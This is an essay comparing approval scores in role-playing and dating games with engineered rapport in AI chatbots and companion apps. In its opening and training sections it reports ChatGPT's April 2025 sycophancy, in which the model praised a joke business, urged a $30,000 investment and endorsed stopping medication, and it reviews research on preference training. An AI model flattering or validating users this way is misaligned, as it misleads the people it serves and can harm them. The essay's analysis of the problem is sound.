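# Companion approval systems in games and what they show about engineered rapport in AI assistants

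## What game companions and AI assistants have in common

Companions are a standard part of role-playing video games. They are characters whom the program controls, and they travel with the player's character and have a relationship with it. In *Dragon Age: Origins* (BioWare, 2009), the player can find an amulet that belonged to the mother of Alistair, a young warrior who is one of the companions. Only Alistair will take it, according to Altered Gamer's *Dragon Age Origins Gift Guide*. When the player gives it to him, the game displays a notice that Alistair approves, with a number of points beside it, and opens a new conversation in which he talks about the amulet. According to Jørgensen's *Game Characters as Narrative Devices* (2010), a player who is nice to Alistair and keeps giving him gifts will befriend him, and he will then trust the player's character with a personal quest.

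In late April 2025, a user asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about a joke business idea, selling "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to the user's Reddit post, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* recounts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists a more serious case from the same days, in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew that version of the model within the week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described it as "overly flattering or agreeable".

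Game companions and AI assistants both give people pleasant responses shaped by a score that measures approval. Alistair's score in *Dragon Age: Origins* records how much he likes the player, who tries to raise it, whereas ChatGPT is trained to raise a score that records how much people like its replies.

### The terms

An affinity system is the set of rules a game uses to store and change a character's regard for the player. The approval score is the number that records this regard, whether or not the player can see it. Designers use the score for gating, which makes some scenes, abilities or intimacies available only above a set level, as with Alistair's quest. They also attach reactive dialogue to it, meaning lines that acknowledge something the player has done or chosen, such as the talk about the amulet.

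An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A companion app is a chatbot that a company sells as a friend or partner. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) quotes one app's store page, which offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) separates the two by what their makers build them to do. Companion apps answer with empathy where an assistant would be neutral, have no particular task to finish, and aim at a long-term bond. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) draws a similar line between companion apps and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

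The distinction between companion apps and assistants is less clear in use, since people grow attached to assistants and ask companion apps for information. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out that both increasingly run on the same underlying software, so what distinguishes a companion is its relational purpose. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) deals with people who have romantic relationships with AI systems, some of them with ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design for that purpose.

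Rapport is a person's sense of being liked, understood and in tune with another party, so it requires very little of that party. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that ran on a simple script, and was horrified to find that its users credited it with deep understanding and empathy. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an early case of what people now feel for companion apps.

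A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided rapport. Researchers first used the term for audiences' attachment to media figures, who do not know that a given viewer exists. In *Game Character*, Blom extends it to romances between players and game characters. The fit is a little awkward because Alistair, unlike a film star, does respond to the player, though only with lines that BioWare's writers finished before the player bought the game. The term fits chatbots even less well, and De Freitas distinguishes them from celebrities because they answer the individual user.

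An AI system is sycophantic when it excessively agrees with, flatters or validates a user. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account of the April update, lists symptoms that go well beyond compliments, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

### When rapport counts as engineered

Rapport is engineered when design or training choices produce it to gain approval, use or payment rather than to serve the user's interests. This does not require bad intent. Rauh and colleagues similarly treat "dark patterns" as manipulative interface features that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. That seems right for rapport too. OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to encourage a joke business, but the lack of intent would not make the encouragement less harmful to the user with $30,000 to lose.

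Warmth alone is not a fault, because it is often what the user needs. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measure sycophancy by counting only inappropriate agreement, where a reply validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. A model that agrees with a user who is right, or acknowledges a real grief, is not sycophantic by this measure. De Freitas makes a similar distinction for companion apps. In his view, they can keep constant availability, validation and empathic replies, because these support a secure attachment, but should remove features that exploit the user's urge to look after others, such as guilt appeals and a show of distress when the user tries to leave.

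Players' rapport with Alistair is mostly not engineered under this definition, even though BioWare wrote every word he speaks, because players buy the game to have that rapport and the design serves their interests. A game that sold the gifts for real money would be harder to classify. So is a companion app that remembers a user's bad week, because remembering it may both comfort the user and keep them subscribed. Classifying features like these requires looking at what happens to the user.

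### Who scores whom

In *Dragon Age*, the player adapts to the companions, and the game rewards this. Waern's *I'm in love with someone that doesn't exist!!* describes the incentives. A high approval score makes companions fight better, and above a certain level it gives the player flirtatious dialogue options. A romance then raises approval much further. Waern observes that, purely in terms of gameplay, the best strategy seems to be to court most of the available companions one after another.

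Players who follow that policy learn what each companion likes to hear and say it, which is pandering. Women Write About Comics' *Love in the Age of Dragons* complains that courting Alistair comes down to giving him things and "making sure he hears what he wants to hear". David Gaider, a senior writer on the series, objected similarly to *The Witcher*, a rival game that rewarded each conquest with a collectible card. In PC Gamer's *Dragon Age lead writer on romances*, he says the cards turned every female character into "a puzzle to be solved". Brierley-Beare, who has drawn up a taxonomy of romance in big-budget games, notes that romance can be a skill-based challenge for the player to complete. Throughout, the player adapts to the character's tastes, which stay as the writers set them.

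Players adjust their behavior to win the approval of a companion such as Alistair, who does not adapt to their preferences. With an AI assistant, the program adjusts to the user, and if either side panders, it is the program. OpenAI describes a stage of training in which the model writes replies, the company rates them using several signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind of reply more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI concluded that such feedback had probably amplified the shift toward agreement. In *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of attitudes to love between humans and AI, one young adult counted this kind of adjustment as an advantage of an AI partner: "The AI adapts to my preferences."

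Another difference is that a player of *Dragon Age* sees the points come in and knows which remark earned them, while a user of an assistant sees no score. The assistant's scoring took place before the conversation began, and the ratings came from other people or from models used in their place.

Researchers disagree about whether approval scores in training make assistants sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the theoretical case that they do: if the people who compare replies tend to prefer those that match the user's premise, training will pick up that tendency and strengthen it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models, using copies their developers had released from each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic before preference training, the stage that adjusts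 a model toward the replies people rate higher, as they were at the end. That stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between replies and found only a weak preference for the more agreeable one, of between 1.5 and 10.6 points.

These results considerably weaken the causal story. But they come from small models and public collections, and a company that trains on its own users' clicks may get a different result, as OpenAI apparently did. Either way, developers score people's approval, among other things, and the model is what changes. Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the flattery enters earlier, through the example texts developers select, which is also a design choice.

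### A short history

The approval score came to prominence in Japan through dating simulations, games in which the player tries to win a character's love within a fixed stretch of game time. These games are almost entirely about raising that score. The genre took shape there in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and Konami's *Tokimeki Memorial* (1994) made it popular. The player is a high-school student with a dozen girls to court, and good answers and well-chosen dates raise a character's affection. The game had sold 1.1 million copies by 1996.

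Virtual pets followed almost at once. Blom dates the rise of affectionate relationships with virtual companions to the mid-1990s and traces them from Bandai's Tamagotchi (1996) to voice assistants such as Alexa. The Tamagotchi displayed a creature a few dozen pixels across, which its owner fed, cleaned and played with using three buttons. It died if neglected, so children took theirs into class to keep them alive, as FoAM's *Companions in games* records. Owners become attached to such a pet by meeting its needs, and it does not judge what they say. The show of distress that De Freitas objects to in companion apps appeals to much the same impulse to look after something.

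BioWare brought affinity into long, story-driven role-playing games. Jørgensen names *Baldur's Gate II* and *Star Wars: Knights of the Old Republic* as its early successes with character-centred stories, and *Dragon Age: Origins* then tied approval to gifts, quests, combat and romance. *Mass Effect 2*, which came out three months later, replaced the running score with one personal mission per companion. Completing it makes the companion loyal, which unlocks new abilities and affects who survives the ending. Approval systems have remained in use, and EA's *Romance guide* for *Dragon Age: The Veilguard* (2024) advises players on how to build approval with the game's seven companions, all of whom the player can romance.

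Companion apps offer a relationship with a character outside a game's story. In 2014, Microsoft developed Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot meant for emotional engagement rather than productivity. Replika followed a few years later and was downloaded half a million times in April 2020, at the height of the pandemic. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. They examined five of the most popular by hand and found that levels and other features visibly borrowed from games were common.

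AI assistants developed rapport with users later than game companions did, and their makers did not set out to build it. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much even a year before. User ratings could have led the makers of assistants to similar results without any borrowing from games.

### What a comparison can and cannot show

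Games are useful for comparison because their companion systems have separate parts. A rule decides how many points a gift earns, a scene opens once approval reaches a certain level, and the character speaks lines from a script. When players report that they felt something, a researcher can ask which part came just before, or look at a game that lacks it. *Mass Effect 2* and *Dragon Age: Origins*, for example, come from the same studio and tell the same sort of story, but only *Dragon Age: Origins* keeps a running approval score. An assistant's reply can't be divided this way, because one model produces the praise, agreement, tone and memory of earlier conversations together, and no writer decided on the lines. Games can therefore give people who study assistants a list of specific parts to look for, with the response that each tends to produce.

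Even for that list, some of the evidence is modest. Waern's study draws on 62 forum posts, blog entries and articles, which she collected until no new kinds of attachment turned up. It shows that some players feel love, guilt and jealousy over companions. Her method could not show how many players do, as she acknowledges.

Games are a poor guide to how large an effect will be in assistants. A player knows that Alistair is fictional and risks little by pleasing him, whereas the user with the business plan was asking about real money. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) comes closest to measuring the difference directly. In it, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for good. They expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite game character, but the difference in expected disappointment was small (74.9 against 70.0 on a 100-point scale) and not statistically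 significant. The participants came from Replika's own forums, so they were devoted to one app, and devoted players of *Dragon Age* might well have answered the other way round.

De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users in a similar study ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship on the list. Results for Replika therefore can't be assumed to hold for assistants, and because two chatbots can differ this much, a measurement from a game can't be applied to either of them.

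## How an approval score works

An affinity system is mostly arithmetic. When the player does something, the program looks up the action's point value in a table for one character and adds it to that character's approval score, which stays within fixed limits. If the new score crosses a threshold, the program opens or closes some content, such as a quest or a love scene. Many games then show a notice on the screen so the player knows the action counted.

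As a rule, the new score s′ follows from the old score s like this:

$$s' = \min\big(U,\ \max(L,\ s + m \cdot p_c(a) - d)\big)$$

Here p_c(a) is the number of points for action a in character c's table, and m is a multiplier for special occasions such as birthdays. The decay term d is the number of points lost when the player neglects the character, and it is zero in games without decay. L and U are the lowest and highest possible scores. A scene with threshold θ opens once s′ reaches θ.

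A character's personality affects the score through the table. Bezio's *Into – and Out of – the Friendzone* compares the companions of *Dragon Age: Origins*, noting that Morrigan, a witch, approves of magic and of flouting the rules, while Alistair does not, so the same remark can raise one score and lower the other. The writers also gave them different voices and histories, but their scoring differs only in the numbers.

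### A friendship in numbers

*Stardew Valley* (2016) is a farming game in which the player can befriend a whole village. The Stardew Valley Wiki's *Friendship* page lists the point values and cites the game's code for some of them. Each villager has a meter of ten hearts worth 250 points each, so a full meter takes 2,500. Talking to a villager adds 20 points, once a day. A gift adds 80 points if the villager loves it, 45 if they like it and 20 if they are neutral, while a disliked gift subtracts 20 and a hated one 40. The player can give each villager two gifts a week, and giving both adds another 10 points the next Sunday.

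Linus, a villager whom the player cannot marry, loves yams. If the player starts from zero on a Sunday, when the game's week begins, greets Linus every day and gives him two ordinary yams a week, the player earns 140 points a week for talking, 160 for the yams and the bonus of 10, or 310 in total. After eight weeks the score is 2,480, and one more greeting fills the meter.

| Routine with Linus | Points per week | Day on which he reaches ten hearts |
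|---|---|---|
| Daily greeting, two loved gifts | 310 | 57 |
| Daily greeting, two liked gifts | 240 | 72 |
| Daily greeting, no gifts | 140 | 125 |

A year in the game has 112 days, so the friendship takes just over half a year with the yams and more than a year with greetings alone. These totals leave out quests, festivals and birthdays, which can shorten the time considerably. A birthday gift is worth eight times the usual points and does not count toward the weekly limit. One extra yam on Linus's birthday is worth 640 points, more than two weeks of the full routine, and cuts the total from just over eight weeks to exactly six.

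The quality of a gift matters less than whether it suits the villager. A loved item of the lowest quality earns 80 points, more than the 67.5 for a liked item of the highest quality. Villagers can also react differently to the same behavior. The player loses 25 points with any villager who sees them going through a garbage can, except Linus, with whom they gain 5.

The player unlocks more as the meter fills. At two hearts they may enter a villager's bedroom, and higher levels bring friendlier lines and short scenes. With a villager the player can marry, the meter stops at eight hearts until the player gives them a bouquet. At ten, the player can propose with a pendant, and according to the wiki the villager always accepts. The player has already settled any doubt about the villager's feelings by filling the meter over the preceding weeks.

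### Decay and the cost of neglect

In *Stardew Valley*, a player loses 2 friendship points with an ordinary villager for each day without a greeting. The loss stops once the meter is full. The decay is very slow. In *friendship question*, a discussion on the game's Steam forum, a player calculates that ignoring someone for a whole year loses 224 points, less than a single liked birthday gift gives back. Some players still find it a burden. In *Friendship Point Decay*, RBM asks whether the game really expects people to greet everyone in town every day, and says there isn't enough time.

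The daily penalty for not greeting a character rises with intimacy. The player loses 10 points a day after giving a bouquet and 20 after marrying, and the loss in marriage continues even with a full meter. Greetings mainly earn points before the wedding, but afterwards they also prevent losses. A player who ignored a spouse for a year would lose 2,240 points, nearly nine hearts out of fourteen.

The dating simulation *Tokimeki Memorial* has a much harsher penalty. A girl whom the player dates too rarely becomes angry and gossips to her friends, which severely lowers the other girls' love meters as well. Players call this a "bomb". By the middle of the game the player has met many girls, and preventing bombs becomes the main concern. Players commonly date the girls in rotation, spending afternoons with some they don't want to court. The score is only partly visible. The player phones a friend,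 Yoshio, who reports what each girl thinks of him on a seven-stage scale. Konami made bombs less important and easier to avoid in the later games.

*Coral Island*, a farming game much like *Stardew Valley*, has no decay, according to the Coral Island Wiki's *Relationship* page. Its later hearts require more points instead, with 550 for the sixth compared with 300 for the first. This slows the player down, as decay does, but doesn't penalize them for staying away.

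### Why the score invites pandering

The update rule doesn't account for whether the player is sincere. Someone who defends magic to Morrigan out of conviction earns the same points as someone who read in a guide that she likes it. If the rewards depend on the score alone, the best answer in any conversation is the one with the highest value in that character's table, regardless of what the player believes or just told another companion. Women Write About Comics criticizes *Dragon Age* for this, saying its love interests never consider that the player "might have lied to or manipulated them".

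A single number also cannot show where its points came from. In *Stardew Valley*, two greetings more than make up for being caught at the garbage can. In *Dragon Age: Origins*, gifts always raise approval, and Bezio describes them as a way to bribe companions. The critic at Women Write About Comics jokes that Alistair will still love a player who hands him a thousand dog bones. A few losses are harder to offset. One choice in *Stardew Valley* can remove 1,500 points with a villager named Penny, and the player can earn them back with almost five weeks of the best routine above.

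Players also need to know the table before they can exploit it, and the games help them learn it. *Stardew Valley* keeps a log of each villager's known tastes, and villagers who have reached one heart may mention what their friends and relatives love or hate. Companions in *Origins* reveal their preferences in conversation. This is a nice way to reward listening, since a player who remembers that Leliana likes blue shoes has paid attention to her. But the same attention also benefits a player who doesn't care about Leliana and wants her to fight better.

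Gaider, the *Dragon Age* writer, wanted players to learn how companions react but remain unsure of them. In Kill Screen's interview *David Gaider*, he explains that a character has to react consistently so that the player learns "exactly what kinds of responses generate a specific reaction". Later he argues that nobody's reactions should be absolute: "You can't say, if you impart A, then you get B back." He would rather the player never knew quite where they stood. He says the approval bar is there because a game cannot show the small gestures by which people read one another. That is a reasonable excuse, but players can see a running total on the bar, which is far more than they could learn from a gesture.

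Asked whether friendships in the game are useful, Gaider acknowledges that approval unlocks some abilities but says that a relationship is "supposed to be its own reward". For many players it surely is, but the game also gives combat bonuses, and Waern's observation shows that pursuing them leads a player to court most of the companions in turn. A designer who wants the relationship to be the reward has a reason to remove the other rewards.

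*Dragon Age: The Veilguard* (2024) is the most recent game in the series from BioWare, the studio whose closure EA announced in *BioWare Update* (2026). Every companion in the game has a Relationship Level. LeBlanc (2024), in *How Romance And Relationships Work In Dragon Age*, reports from a visit to the studio that the level depends on what the player says to companions, whether they help them and what they do in the wider world. Each new level gives a skill point to spend on that companion's abilities, or two points according to the Epic Games Store's guide to the finished game. Corinne Busche, the game's director, likened relationships to another way to "level up" the companions. *Dragon Age: The Veilguard's companions can fall in love with each other*, published by Rock Paper Shotgun, calls the idea "dryly synthetic" and compares it to grinding, the repetitive work that players do for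 points.

### Rewarding disagreement

*Dragon Age II* (2011) was meant to remove the need to agree with companions. Its lead designer, Mike Laidlaw, wanted to "torpedo the concept of 'negative'", as he put it in Destructoid's *Keep your friends close*. Players gain friendship by sharing a companion's views, or rivalry by repeatedly opposing what drives the companion. Both open content and strengthen the companion in combat. GameBanshee's *Dragon Age II Video Interview* reports that Laidlaw called the arrangement "agreeing to disagree".

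The score now runs from full rivalry to full friendship, with zero in the middle. Content opens when the score's distance from zero reaches the threshold, |s| ≥ θ, rather than when the score itself does. Kotaku's *Realizing the difference between Friendship and Rivalry* welcomed the change because players no longer had to flatter a companion to advance the story.

Rivalry also has its own stories. Anders, a mage who shares his body with a spirit called Justice, confesses to a rival who is romancing him that he has gaps in his memory and feels unable to control the spirit. Women Write About Comics points out that he keeps this from a friend. That seems to me the best thing about the system, since players learn something by arguing with Anders that they would miss by humouring him.

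In *Friends & Rivals* (2013), a blog post written during work on a book chapter about the game, Bezio values the scale for another reason. It measures only where the player stands with one companion, whose judgment may be wrong, while many role-playing games, including BioWare's own, place the player on a line between good and evil. Bezio adds that the mechanic doesn't make the game noticeably more fun.

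The scale removes the penalty for disagreeing with a companion, but it penalizes players who agree with him only some of the time. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a player faces twenty choices that matter to Anders, each worth 5 points, and answers honestly, agreeing with him on ten. The gains and losses cancel, so the score ends at zero and the player unlocks nothing. A player who opposed him every time would reach 100 points of rivalry and see everything that rivalry offers. Some companions leave for good if the player has built up too little friendship or rivalry. The sensible strategy is to pick one or the other for each companion early and stick to it, which still means choosing what to say for the points.

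Players found other ways to manage the score. Companions in *Dragon Age II* react only to quests the player brings them on. Fenris, a former slave, distrusts mages, so a player who wants to free some mages and stay friends with him can leave him at home. Bezio describes players who kept one party for helping mages, another for fighting slavers and a third for breaking the law. Once a score reaches either end of the scale, it stays there, though the companion may still grumble about the player's choices.

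Before the game came out, the critic at Destructoid worried instead that relationships mean little when failure has no consequences. According to GameBanshee's *Dragon Age II Retrospective Video Interview*, Gaider still considers the system a good idea that was explained poorly to players used to *Origins*. A better explanation might have led more players to try rivalry, but it would not have helped the undecided player.

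### Hiding the score

*Dragon Age: Inquisition* (2014) has no approval bar. A notice appears when a companion approves or disapproves, but it gives no number, and the player can't look up the total. This upset Bezio at first, but she came to love it. She couldn't tell whether Vivienne, a haughty court mage, was short with her out of dislike or by temperament, and she felt relieved whenever a companion asked for help, because it meant they didn't hate her. To her, the companions felt "more like people and less like objects to be managed". Bezio is only one player, and a scholar of these games who was looking closely, but her account fits what Gaider had said he wanted.

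Hiding the total does little to prevent pandering. The notices still give the direction of every change, which is most of what a player needs to learn which actions earn approval. *You weren't there!*, a critic's essay on the game, observes that players who know what earns approval can shape their responses around it. Players can also look this up on Fextralife, a player-written wiki with a page for each of nine companions that lists the actions affecting their approval. Hiding the score therefore works only on players who don't use guides, and they were perhaps the least likely to pander anyway. *Baldur's Gate 3* (2023), from the Belgian studio Larian, also announces a companion's approval without a number, so its players can use the same shortcut.

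BioWare made two less conspicuous but more far-reaching changes in *Inquisition*. Companions respond to what the player does even when they are absent, so the player can no longer avoid their disapproval by leaving them out of the party. A single decision also raises many companions' scores or lowers them, in different directions for different companions, so the player has to disappoint somebody.

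The other change was to gate less content behind approval. Before release, Gaider told Game Informer that approval had gated much of a companion's content in the earlier games (Watts, 2013, *Dragon Age: Inquisition attempting more nuanced romance*). In *Inquisition*, he said, more of that content would follow from events in the story, and approval would affect "the nature of the conversation". A companion who disliked a decision would say so but could remain a friend or lover. This addresses the cause of the problem, because a player has little reason to chase a number that changes only the tone of a scene. However, Bezio found that approval still triggered some quests and that the romances still appeared to depend on it.

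Daly (2014), in *Dragon Age 3*, quotes another of Laidlaw's aims for the game, "Let's not have gifts that buy affection", and reports that he also did not want romances to lead up to sex. Gifts had returned by *The Veilguard* ten years later. EA's own guide to that game lists buying them among the ways to win over a companion, along with taking the companion's side and bringing them on quests.

### Characters who refuse or leave

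A character can also turn the player down. Laidlaw came to think the romances in *Dragon Age II*, where nearly every companion was open to both men and women, felt "too convenient". He told PC Gamer's *The making of Dragon Age* that for *Inquisition* he worked from the idea that "not everybody is for everybody". Sera accepts only women, Dorian only men, and Solas only female elves. The player can often flirt with them anyway, but they eventually say no if the player persists. Bezio admires this because the characters no longer exist to fulfil wishes.

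Gaider had predicted that such refusals would be unpopular. In the blog essay that PC Gamer reported, he wrote that some players of *Mass Effect 3* thought they should have been able to cure Thane, a dying companion, because they had romanced him. He was partly right about the refusals. Women Write About Comics describes straight male players who were offended by Sera's, and modifications to the game that made her bisexual. Before the release, BioWare published a guide to which companions were available. Laidlaw explained in PC Gamer's *Dragon Age: Inquisition "romance guide" spills the beans* that someone could play for a long time before finding out that a companion wasn't interested. The guide was considerate, but it also removed most of the uncertainty from the courtship.

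These refusals depend only on the gender and race the player picked at the start. A male character can't win Sera's love however much she approves of him, but this restriction makes it no harder for a female character to win her by saying the right things.

In *Dragon Age II*, Isabela, a pirate, can leave at the end of the second act, and four other companions can leave at the end of the third, unless their friendship or rivalry score is high enough. The possibility of leaving makes a companion seem to have a will of her own, but it also makes the score matter more, since a player who neglects it can lose a fighter and the rest of her story. If only friendship counted, this threat would give players a strong reason to pander, but rivalry counts too, which weakens that reason. Dorian's departure in *Inquisition* gives players no such reason because no score can prevent it. He tells even a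 player who has romanced him that he must go home to Tevinter, his own country.

Gaider still prefers casts in which the player can't romance everyone, according to GamesRadar, which contrasts his view with *Baldur's Gate 3*, where the whole main cast is romanceable. *The Veilguard* also made all its companions romanceable, but Busche added a kind of rival, in that a companion the player ignores may start a relationship with another member of the team.

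### Affection as payment

The most common complaint about these systems, usually called "kindness coins", is that they present affection as something the player buys. Represent Me's *Kindness Coins* describes a small game of that title, which the developer Arden released in 2013. The game was inspired by the saying that girls are not machines that dispense sex once someone has put in enough kindness, and its courted characters make the complaint themselves. According to Kotaku Australia, Arden wanted to know what a dating game is like for the characters, who otherwise exist to wait for the player to choose them. A designer writing on the industry site Game Developer compares romance in *Stardew Valley* to a vending machine and calls the idea of buying affection toxic.

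The first of the critics' two claims is that the games reflect, and may encourage, a belief that being nice enough entitles a person to sex. Women Write About Comics says that *Dragon Age* mirrors this belief but did not create it. The angry reaction to Sera fits that reading, but it cannot show whether the games taught those players this belief.

The other criticism is about craft, and it is easier to support. The designer Michelle Clough made it in a talk at the 2022 Game Developers Conference, and *Old school romance mechanics sell players, characters, and game developers short* (Knoop, 2022) summarises her argument. She argued that kindness coins make very different characters fall in love by the same steps, treat gratitude or respect as desire, and leave the player's character with no personality beyond being nice. Axios' *A possible solution to video games' romance problem* (2022) names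 *Mass Effect* and *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* among the large games that Clough had in mind. BioWare's own Mac Walters made a similar criticism while working on *Mass Effect: Andromeda*, objecting in Den of Geek's *Bringing Players Agency in Mass Effect* to romances in which the player keeps talking to someone until love becomes inevitable.

Clough herself gives the designers' reply, which is largely practical. A score is easy to program into a big, open-ended game and easy for a writer to plan around. It is "robust enough to build an entire game by itself", but it also fits easily into a bigger project. Without it, a writer has to decide separately what each companion thinks of each thing the player might have done, which takes time and money. *Inquisition* attempted some of this but still used an underlying score.

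Clough's alternative is a "chemistry card tower". Each character finds certain traits attractive, such as a way of fighting, a style of dress or a sense of humour, and attraction builds as the player's character shows more of them. This is still a table of inputs, and a determined player could choose traits to suit a favourite. But the player's character has to carry those traits everywhere, which makes it difficult to pander by being shy for one companion and brash for the next. Hiding the score does not create that difficulty. Iron Bull, a mercenary in *Inquisition*, already works a little like this, because he takes an interest only after the player has killed a dragon.

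She also suggests leaving part of the outcome to luck. In *Monster Prom*, a game about finding a date for a school dance, a player can say all the right things and still go alone. Chance means that enough kind acts no longer guarantee love, but a character who refuses because of a bad roll has no more reason for it than one who accepts because of a gift.

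## How written reactions make a character seem to respond

A player who has raised Alistair's approval score in *Dragon Age: Origins* notices the change mostly because Alistair talks differently. The score alone can't trigger all of those lines, because a total doesn't show that the player once gave him his mother's amulet. The program needs a separate record of that event, called a flag. The writers attach a condition to a line so that Alistair speaks it only if the flag is on. Most reactive dialogue uses conditions of this sort.

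### Acknowledgements and callbacks

The simplest reaction doesn't need a flag, because it immediately follows the choice. The writers script a reply for each option on a menu, and the character gives that reply when the player picks the option. Since the menu offers only options that the writers have already answered, the character never seems to misunderstand the player.

The replies can also be fairly general. Rennick and Roberts sorted 355 dialogue choices from 23 role-playing games in *Improving optionality in video game dialogue with Trope-Informed Design*. In 66% of the choices, the options differed mainly in their social function, most often accepting or declining something, or being polite or rude. A companion can thank a player who accepts and grumble at one who refuses without mentioning the player's reasons.

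Some choices get even less response. *Towards a Theory of Choice Poetics*, by Mawhorter, Mateas and colleagues, uses the term "false choice" for one where every option leads to the same outcome. It notes that in some *Mass Effect* menus, several options make the hero speak the same line. A "flavor choice", such as a name or a hair color, has small effects that may last the whole game but doesn't change the course of events. The paper suggests that flavor choices may affect players' sense of who they are in the game more than their consequences would warrant, because people make them for personal reasons.

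In a callback, the program stores a choice and a character brings it up hours later, when the player may have forgotten making it. According to Mawhorter and colleagues, a delayed effect makes the original choice seem more important than it did at the time, though many critics advise against such effects because players can't see them coming. Singh (2026) views delay more favorably in *Narrative Trust in Choice-Based Games*. In *The Witcher 3*, players may learn the fate of a character called the Bloody Baron long after the decisions that settled it. Singh argues that players come to trust a game if they can still connect its responses with what they meant to do, however few options they had. Singh bases this argument on a close reading of four games, illustrated with comments from a survey of 138 players, and makes no statistical claim.

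### Conversations on a timer

In *Baldur's Gate II* (2000), BioWare also made companions start conversations at set intervals. The conversations came in a fixed order, and the player answered from a menu. Gaider, who wrote three of the game's four romances, recalls in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I'm the least romantic guy* that he sat down with another writer, Lukas Kristjanson, "figuring out time-based conversation triggers so that your relationship grows". He described a similar sequence to Craddock in *Beneath a Starless Sky*, where the personal quest of Valygar, a ranger, could begin after his third talk with the player.

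The fixed order makes the relationship seem to deepen, and the timer lets the companion speak first. A player might have spent half an hour fighting through a dungeon when Aerie, one of the love interests, asks to talk. The timer triggered her request, but the player can easily imagine that she has been thinking about something. Unlike an approval threshold, the timer only requires the player to keep playing.

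However, timers can start conversations at the wrong moment because they run independently of the story. Aerie may start to describe her winged people just after the party has killed a gang of slavers. The romance with Jaheira, a druid, was much longer than the others, and its triggers interfered with those of her personal quest. In GamesRadar+'s *Baldur's Gate 2 writer was unconvinced anyone would care about romance*, Kristjanson remembers that the lead designer, James Ohlen, eventually put a sign reading "If it's about Jaheira, don't knock" on his door.

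### Notices that a character will remember

Telltale's adventure game *The Walking Dead* (2012) conveys a character's reaction through a line of text. After many of the player's choices, a small notice appears in the top-left corner of the screen. Sarian, in *No Going Back*, gives the usual wording as "X will remember this", where X is the character the player is talking to. The best-known notice is about Clementine, a little girl whose parents are missing. Den of Geek's *The Walking Dead* attributes that notice's appeal to ambiguity, since players wondered what exactly she would remember and whether it would matter later.

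The notice leads players to expect a callback, whether or not the writers have written one. Gameranx describes a scene in which the player takes sides in an argument. The game displays a notice that Carley, one of the survivors, will remember this, and a moment later another character shoots her in the head. The scene is shocking partly because earlier notices have led players to expect Carley to live long enough to bring the matter up.

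Telltale's games also open by announcing that "the story is tailored by how you play". PC Gamer's *Telltale's choices aren't about plot, but something more significant* reports that this disappointed many players, who expected to change the plot radically and found that the games lead everyone back to the same path. Sarian defends the design while accepting that the choices may have no long-term consequences. In Sarian's reading, the dilemmas teach the player a theme, and the second season of *The Walking Dead* ends by testing whether the player has learned it. The ending depends on the player's answer to that test, not on the choices that the notices had marked.

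### Testing the illusion of agency

Gaider told Craddock that BioWare's writers looked for things that let players feel they had agency "even in cases where they did not". He called this "a bit of a shell game". Agency here means the power to act meaningfully in a story and see the results. *Agency informing techniques in interactive narratives* (Day, 2018) separates theoretical agency, the freedom a game really gives, from perceived agency, the player's satisfaction at seeing an action take effect. Players have an illusion of agency when they have perceived agency without theoretical agency.

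In 2012, Fendt, Harrison and colleagues, in *Achieving the Illusion of Agency*, tested whether acknowledgement alone could produce it. They wrote a short text adventure about Stump Junkman, a monster slayer looking for the king's lost crown. It has six decisions with two options each, and it exists in three versions:

- In the branching version, two of the six decisions lead to different events. Each choice gets an immediate descriptive reply, and the text mentions the branching choices again later.
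- In the acknowledgement version, the story is the same whatever the player does, but each choice still gets its own reply. A player who picks the crossbow reads about oiling its gears.
- In the minimal version, the story is equally fixed and both options get the same bare reply, such as "You grab your weapon and head out."

Fendt and colleagues built the two linear versions from the path that most players of the branching version had taken. To keep the content comparable, they included only the 52 branching players who had followed that path. The analysis also covered 54 players of the acknowledgement version and 44 of the minimal one. After playing, participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed with five statements about agency. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions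 had the same effect. By convention, a value of 0.05 or less counts as significant.

| Statement | Branching against acknowledgement | Branching against minimal | Acknowledgement against minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| My actions were meaningful | 0.141 | **0.015** | 0.160 |
| My actions were important to the story's progress | 0.223 | **0.009** | **0.039** |
| I could see the results of my actions | 0.123 | **0.011** | 0.108 |
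| Other choices would have changed the story | **0.030** | **0.003** | 0.153 |
| I had control over what I wanted to control | 0.084 | **0.032** | 0.254 |

The branching version beat the minimal one on all five statements but beat the acknowledgement version on only one, which was whether other choices would have changed the story. Players of the branching version were right that they would have. Fendt and colleagues took this as moderate support for their first hypothesis, that acknowledgement gives players a similar sense of agency to real branching. Their second hypothesis, that acknowledgement would beat minimal feedback, held for only one of the five statements, and they report that it failed.

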